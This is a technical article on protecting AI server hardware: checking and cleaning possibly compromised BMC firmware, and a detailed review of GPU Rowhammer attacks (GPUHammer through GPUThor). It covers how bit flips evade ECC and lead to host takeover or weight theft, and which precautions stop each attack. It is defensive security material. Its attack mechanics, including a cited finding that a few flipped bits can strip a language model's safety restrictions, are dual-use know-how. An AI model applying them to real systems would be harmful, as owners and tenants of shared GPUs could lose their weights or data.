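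The last check is attestation, in which another machine compares signed measurements of the firmware with the vendor's reference values. Once the rollout ends, the owner has to remove the old version's values from the accepted list. Otherwise a server that missed the update, or that an attacker downgraded, would still pass. Attestation also depends on measuring the code the device actually runs. If Supermicro's BMCs had used the same false table to select what to measure, the altered firmware could have produced correct measurements. Altered firmware would be much harder to hide from a separate chip that reads all of the BMC's storage.

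These tests take a few days on one or two servers of each model, so owners can do them while the test group is running. Attestation is the only one they need to do on every server.

### Servers that an attacker may have reached before the patch

Patching a vulnerability doesn't necessarily remove an attacker who has already exploited it. In 2021, researchers found malware called iLOBleed in HPE's iLO 4 baseboard management controllers (BMCs), where it had been since about 2020. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, the malware faked the installation and remained in place. It could also wipe the server's disks. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks wouldn't have removed it, because a BMC has its own storage.

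Attackers can also hide code in a BMC's settings. Moore describes a flaw, CVE-2026-65221, in which a BMC restores an unsigned backup of its settings, and the backup can contain code that runs at every start. The attack doesn't change the firmware, and resetting the BMC doesn't remove it. A check of the firmware alone could therefore find nothing wrong, and an administrator who restored the old settings after an update might reinstall the attacker's code.

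Before patching, the owner should decide which servers an attacker could have reached. The strongest reasons for suspicion are a BMC that was open to the internet, unknown accounts or logins in its records, and unexplained connections on the management network. If attackers were already using the flaw when the patch came out, the owner should suspect every BMC that outsiders or tenants could reach.

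The owner should disconnect a suspect server and copy the BMC's storage before changing anything, since an update could destroy the evidence. A technician can then write known-good firmware directly to the storage chip with external equipment, or replace the board. Using the BMC's own update function would mean trusting the component under suspicion. The technician should copy and replace the start-up firmware in the same way, because a BMC can often rewrite it. Staff should then re-enter the settings from a trusted record and change every password and key that the server held.

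Other machines may need attention. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that one compromised BMC can give an attacker lasting access to a whole fleet. This is most likely when the BMCs share a password or can connect to each other. If the suspect server held model weights, the developer should assume the attacker may have copied them and should check network records for large transfers.

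Cleaning all 1,250 servers in the example this way would take one technician more than 31 working weeks, assuming an hour per server. If the cluster's BMCs are well isolated and there is no sign of intrusion, the owner can reasonably clean only the servers that were exposed and read the storage chips of a random sample of the rest. If any chip in the sample contains altered firmware, the owner should stop relying on the BMCs' own reports and inspect every BMC.

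## Running AI workloads on chips with flaws that no update can fix

AMD plans no fix for a remote-management flaw in its MI300X accelerator, and NVIDIA can't change the fuse controller in the GA100 chips it has already sold. Owners of chips with flaws that won't be fixed have to decide whether to keep using them, for what work, and with which precautions.

Rowhammer, a physical weakness of memory chips, is the best-documented example on GPUs. A program that repeatedly reads one part of memory can change nearby bits it isn't allowed to modify. Since July 2025, five studies have demonstrated this on NVIDIA cards with GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstation and gaming GPUs. Most large AI servers, including the DGX B200, use another type called HBM, and nobody has publicly demonstrated the attack on a GPU with HBM.

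### How reading memory can change it

DRAM, the ordinary kind of working memory, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory must refresh every row many times a second. To read a cell, the chip activates the whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. If a program activates one row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighboring row can flip.

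The RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, has a built-in defense that tracks frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbors early. It can track only 16 rows at a time in each bank (a section of a memory chip), so an attacker can evade it by activating many other rows as decoys. No update can change the cell spacing or enlarge the tracker, though a driver update could make the bit flips harder to exploit.

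### How ECC corrects one flip and can hide three

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that let the memory controller repair or detect flipped bits. The common version corrects one flip in a group of bits and detects two, but it can fail when three flip.

Put the data bits 1, 0, 1 and 1 in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit group. The other four positions hold check bits, which the controller chooses so that each of these sets contains an even number of 1s:

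- Check 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Check 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Check 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- Overall check: all eight positions

The stored group is 01100110. When the controller reads it back, it repeats the checks and adds up the numbers of the ones that fail. If the overall check also fails, the controller treats the error as a single flipped bit at the position given by the sum. If the overall check passes but others fail, at least two bits have flipped and the controller can't repair them.

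| Flipped positions | What the controller reads | Failed numbered checks | Overall check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 01100010 | 2 and 4, sum 6 | Fails | Restores position 6; the data is correct |
| 3 and 6 | 01000010 | 1 and 4, sum 5 | Passes | Reports an error it can't correct |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 01000000 | 2 | Fails | "Corrects" position 2; the data becomes 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last case, the controller records a successful repair and gives the program the wrong data.

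NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code it uses. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from the errors on an A6000 that the card adds eight check bits to every 128 bits of data. Detecting every double flip would take nine check bits, so either the layout is slightly different or some double flips go undetected.

### From eight flips to 377,000 per gigabyte

The first study, *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), found only eight bit flips across four memory banks of an A6000 with ECC off. It found none on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-center GPU with HBM. But in a test where the attacker's and the victim's programs took turns on the same GPU, a single flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

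The damage depends on which bit flips. According to *GPUHammer* (2025), the models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, in which a few bits, called the exponent, set the number's size. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Of the four flips the team tried on the models, two hit this bit, while the others hit less important bits and hardly changed the accuracy. The attack relied on a memory manager that immediately gives freed memory to the next program, which let the attacker place the victim's weights in a vulnerable spot.

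Users would soon notice a model that gets everything wrong. Later attacks were more dangerous because they changed the GPU's *page tables*, which determine what memory each program can use. A program that changes its own page table can read and write other programs' memory, including model weights.

Three groups published attacks of this kind around the start of April 2026. The GDDRHammer team tested 25 cards from two NVIDIA generations and averaged about 95 bit flips per bank on the A6000. The GeForge team counted 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 gaming card and 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

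Both teams could take over the whole computer, but only with its IOMMU off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device may read or write. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) says the BIOS disables it by default. Tom's Hardware confusingly says GeForge works "even when" the IOMMU is disabled, as if disabling it made the attack harder.

The third attack worked with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to a small part of the driver's memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the driver used some of this data without checking it. After taking control of an A6000, they used this flaw to take control of the host too. They also copied a language model's weights and secret cryptographic keys from GPU memory. In another test, they changed a single instruction in an NVIDIA math library, which cut models'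 accuracy, in some cases to zero, without changing any weights.

Turning on ECC stopped all four of these attacks but not GPUThor, which the Toronto researchers published in August 2026. Earlier attacks activated the decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor concentrates on the rows that cause the flips and activates them 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

| Study | Published | A6000 flips per GB, ECC off | Host takeover with IOMMU on | Does ECC stop it? |
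|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | 16 | Not attempted | Yes |
| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | No | Yes |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | No | Yes |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | Yes | No |

The worst card in the GPUThor tests, an RTX A5000, had 377,552 bit flips per gigabyte. This is fairly close to the 550,000 that a leading attack has produced in DDR4, a common type of main memory.

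Lin and colleagues tried both methods on four banks of the same A6000. The old method found 22 bit flips and the new one found 57,247, so the increase between 2025 and 2026 came from a better method, not a weaker card. A card that passes today's tests could therefore fail when tested with next year's methods.

### Which cards researchers have taken over

With ECC off, the GPUThor team took over all four cards it tested in detail: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. Each attack took about a minute, including the search for a usable bit flip. The same takeover took between 7 minutes and 22 hours with GPUHammer's method.

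With ECC on, the team demonstrated a takeover only on the A6000. The other three cards were in a cloud whose provider didn't let customers turn on ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) wrongly reported that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on.

Some news coverage also misreports the conditions behind the best-known error counts. The 387 double flips and two triple flips occurred with ECC off, in tests on the four cards, so they show where ECC would probably have failed. With ECC on, the A6000 had 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption, or roughly one uncorrectable error per hour of hammering. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a rate of one every two hours, but that figure comes from tests on a single bank.

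An attacker can take over the ECC-protected card in two ways. In the first, three bits flip and ECC silently produces the wrong data. The attacker can then use the GPUBreach method to reach the host, even with the IOMMU on. In the second, two bits flip and the GPU detects the error, but it takes about 10 milliseconds to stop its programs, which is long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted page table. The team showed a host takeover this way only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the attack on GPU memory took less than two minutes.

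In *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) calls the attack "partially effective" and describes attacks of this kind as largely theoretical. The first description is fair, because the team defeated ECC on only one card and needed days of preparation. The second is inaccurate, because the takeover worked.

The evidence on other hardware is mostly reassuring but thin:

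- **A100:** GPUHammer's method produced no flips. The GPUThor team warns that three flips could get past the A100's ECC too, but this is an inference from how the ECC works.
- **Other HBM cards:** GPUThor caused no flips on an A30, which has HBM2. However, the team cites a 2023 laboratory analysis of Rowhammer in HBM2 chips, so the type of memory alone doesn't rule out the problem.
- **Other GDDR6 cards:** The A10, L4, L40, a laptop RTX 3080 and the newer Ada generation of workstation cards had no flips. Having GDDR6 doesn't necessarily make a card vulnerable to the current method.
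- **Blackwell:** Some of these GPUs can replace part of their memory after repeated failures. The team expects this to slow an attack that relies on double flips, not prevent it, but didn't test a Blackwell card.

The GPUThor team tested only 1 GB of memory on each card that showed no flips. The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, the newest gaming memory, but their list of tested cards doesn't include one with GDDR7. In April, HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* said more cautiously that such cards "seem to be safe".

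GDDR7 and HBM3 also have ECC inside the memory chips. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that it is always on in the Hopper and Blackwell cards that support it. This ECC should make attacks harder, but researchers have defeated similar protection in DDR5 main memory.

The results above are all from NVIDIA cards, so they don't show whether other vendors' GPUs are safe. AMD published its own bulletin, *GPUHammer*, in December 2025. Owners of AMD accelerators should check whether it covers their model and ask AMD about GPUThor.

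### How NVIDIA's advice changed

NVIDIA issued its first notice about the GPU attacks on July 9, 2025, according to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. The company recommended ECC, which was the right defense against the only GPU attack known at the time. The GPUHammer team had already warned that future attacks with several bit flips might get past ECC, as attacks on main memory had.

| Date | Research | NVIDIA's response |
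|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2025 | Toronto team reports GPUHammer | Confirms the problem and recommends ECC |
| July 2025 | GPUHammer becomes public | Notice of July 9 recommends ECC |
| November 11, 2025 | Toronto team reports GPUBreach | Says it may update its notice |
| Early April 2026 | GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach become public | Still recommends ECC |
| April 29, 2026 | Toronto team reports GPUThor | Asks for an embargo until August 25 |
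| August 21, 2026 | GPUThor still under embargo | New notice recommends ECC and IOMMU together, error monitoring and a review of GPU sharing |
| August 25, 2026 | GPUThor paper becomes public | Notice already out |
| November 15, 2026 | Planned release of GPUThor's code | No new notice known |

CyberInsider reported that the researchers also told Google, Microsoft and Amazon's AWS about GPUThor before publication. The embargo lasted 118 days, although there was no patch to wait for. Customers who had followed the 2025 notice spent that time thinking ECC was enough. NVIDIA could have recommended enabling the IOMMU as well as ECC in April, when two of the new attacks depended on the IOMMU being off. That would not have revealed anything about GPUThor.

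The August advice is much better. OSG (2026), the research-computing consortium, passed it on to its members and stressed that neither ECC nor a driver update alone fully solves the problem. According to OSG, NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the demonstrated host takeover. "Limit" is more accurate, because both GPUBreach and GPUThor's triple-flip attack succeeded with the IOMMU on.

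GPUThor has no CVE number, so owners can't rely on scanners or CISA's catalog to alert them to it. Someone has to read the vendor's notices and keep a separate list of flaws that have no patch.

TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* also gave November 15 as the release date for the attack code. It is unclear whether the researchers released it then. The delay gave owners time to prepare, but they should now assume attackers have the code or can write their own from the paper. The code for GPUBreach is already public.

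### Google's $600 reward

Google paid the GPUBreach team only $600 for an attack that can take over a computer, while AMD's bounty program pays up to $30,000 for a hardware flaw. *GPUBreach* won a Distinguished Paper Award at a major academic security conference, so the low reward doesn't mean experts thought the work was poor.

The size of the bounty suggests that Google saw little risk to its own services. This would be reasonable if few of its customers shared vulnerable cards, or if it considered the flaw NVIDIA's responsibility. But the researchers didn't publish Google's reasons, and companies set bounties by their own rules, not by the total harm to everyone who owns the hardware. Google also made its decision when ECC still stopped every known GPU attack. The bounty is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low for a smaller cloud provider that rents out A6000s with ECC off.

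### What each precaution stops

Owners can do a lot without a patch, but each precaution stops only some of the attacks.

| Precaution | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | Single flips, and therefore the four attacks before GPUThor | Crashes from double flips; silent errors from triple flips |
| IOMMU | Host takeover by GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUThor's double-flip attack | Theft or tampering inside GPU memory; GPUBreach's way into the host |
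| No GPU sharing between untrusting tenants | Direct attacks on another tenant's data in the same GPU | Takeover of the host by the card's only user |
| Error monitoring | Slow attacks, if someone responds in time | Fast attacks with ECC off; some silent errors |
| Checks on weights | Continued use of a damaged model | Theft, altered code and brief changes |
| Replacement | Known attacks, if the new card resists them | Attacks that nobody has found yet |

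ECC should be on for any vulnerable card that runs other people's code. In the GPUHammer tests, it slowed AI work on an A6000 by 3% to 10% and used about 6% of the card's memory (3 GB of 48 GB). At a 10% slowdown, an owner would need about 11% more cards to do the same work. Tenants should check the setting, because GPUBreach found two cloud providers offering vulnerable cards with ECC off by default.

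ECC turns most successful attacks into crashes. When an A6000 detects an error it can't correct, it stops every program and needs a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker who caused one such error per hour would keep the machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day, assuming each recovery takes about 18 minutes. That much downtime is bad for a company serving customers, but better than letting the attacker read its model weights.

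The IOMMU should also be on, and an administrator should confirm that it is restricting the GPU. The IOMMU protects the host's memory but not the GPU's, so a model provider that shares a card with an attacker could lose its weights even if the host remained secure.

Separate GPUs are the best protection between tenants, but they may not be enough if the tenants share a host. If two customers run containers on the same server, one who takes over the host can reach the other's data, even if each has their own GPU. Giving each customer a virtual machine with its own GPU is safer. The GPU's driver then runs inside that virtual machine, so a customer who compromises the driver should gain control only of their own virtual machine, provided the IOMMU confines the GPU to that machine's memory.

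NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature may be a cheaper option on cards that support it, because it gives each tenant a separate part of the memory. GPUHammer concludes that this would prevent its attack on another tenant's data. However, GPUBreach lists the feature's effect on its own attack as unknown, so the feature isn't proven to prevent a takeover.

Avoiding GPU sharing costs money, as The Next Web points out, because cloud companies share GPUs to keep them in use. It also doesn't protect an owner who runs untrusted code on their own machine, such as a downloaded package or a GPU program from an AI agent.

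Monitoring works best with ECC on. Preparing the GPUThor takeover on the protected A6000 took four days and caused single bit flips, which ECC would have corrected and counted. An operator who checked those counts every hour would have had a good chance of noticing the attack. After a sudden increase in corrected errors, an unexpected reset or a newly retired memory row, operators should stop untrusted work on that card until someone has investigated.

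Lin and colleagues found that the GPU's counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops counting. The GPU also counts a triple bit flip, the most dangerous error, as a successful correction, so it looks harmless in the record.

The owner can find altered weights by periodically hashing the weights in GPU memory and comparing the result with the hash of a trusted copy. If they differ, the owner should reload the model and look for the cause. A few test questions with known answers would reveal the kind of damage that GPUHammer caused, but could miss a subtler attack. *GPUBreach* cites a study in which flipping at most 25 chosen bits made language models ignore their safety restrictions, and such a model might still do well on ordinary questions. A hash would catch that change unless the attacker had also altered the program that computes it.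 Copying the weights to another machine and checking them there would give greater confidence but take longer.

### When to replace a card

Attackers can't use Rowhammer on an A6000 if only trusted staff use the card and it runs only code they have reviewed. The cheapest remedy is therefore often to reserve the vulnerable cards for that kind of work and use other GPUs for outside customers. For example, if outsiders use a fifth of a company's 100 vulnerable cards, the company might need 20 replacements instead of 100.

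Replacing the chip makes sense when strangers must run their own GPU programs on a machine that holds valuable weights or other secrets, and the owner can't separate the two. It is more urgent if the provider can't turn on ECC. An occasional crash may be an acceptable risk for a cluster used only for harmless public models, but the owner should still isolate its host from more important systems.

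The new card needs to be a different model, because another A6000 would probably have the same weakness. This applies even to free replacements, which some owners may be able to get because NVIDIA's policy covers cards that can no longer retire faulty memory rows. Each bank has eight spare rows, and the GPUThor team pushed a card past that limit within 18 hours. The owner should also find out who was using the failed card, since the apparent defect could be evidence of an attack.

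A data-center GPU with HBM is the safest choice on current evidence, and NVIDIA recommends its data-center products where customers need higher assurance. It may cost far more than a workstation card, so some owners will prefer an Ada card on which the researchers found no flips. That is reasonable for moderate risks, but the owner should keep ECC and the IOMMU on and read new Rowhammer research, since a newer card may resist the attack only because nobody has yet worked out how to get around its defenses.

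### Memory without the flaw, and who would pay for it

Several redesigns could remove the flaw or make it much harder to exploit. With *Per-Row Activation Counting*, the memory counts how often a program activates each row and, when a count gets too high, refreshes the neighboring rows before their bits can flip. Because every row has its own counter, an attacker can't use decoys to overwhelm a small tracker. *Refresh Management* gives the memory extra time for protective refreshes after a certain amount of activity. How well this works depends on whether the memory uses that time to refresh the right rows.

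Stronger ECC would correct more bit flips at once, but it wouldn't prevent them, and it would use more memory and bandwidth than the current version. A third approach adds a cryptographic check to each page table so that the GPU won't use a table that has changed. This would stop the demonstrated takeovers, but it wouldn't stop damage to model weights unless the check covered them too.

Memory makers such as Samsung, which made the memory in the tested A6000, would have to add the counters, and NVIDIA would have to change its memory controllers to work with them. Customers would probably face higher prices or slightly slower cards. NVIDIA could offer the redesigned memory first in products for AI and cloud work, so that people who use a GPU only for games don't have to pay for it.

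None of this would help someone who already owns a vulnerable card, because the memory is soldered to the board and can't be swapped like the main memory in a server. Owners have to pay for slower operation, separate machines or new GPUs themselves unless their contract makes the supplier contribute. A buyer who chose an A6000 after July 2025 because NVIDIA recommended ECC against Rowhammer would have a better case for a partial refund than someone who bought one earlier.

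NVIDIA should pay for the software changes that can still reduce the risk. GPUBreach suggests keeping page tables away from users' data in memory, placing them at unpredictable locations, and having the driver check everything it receives from the GPU. These changes could block the known ways of using a bit flip to take control of the computer, though they couldn't prevent the flips themselves. OSG's account of the August notice doesn't mention a driver with these protections. Customers with vulnerable cards should ask NVIDIA whether it plans to release one, and for which driver branches.
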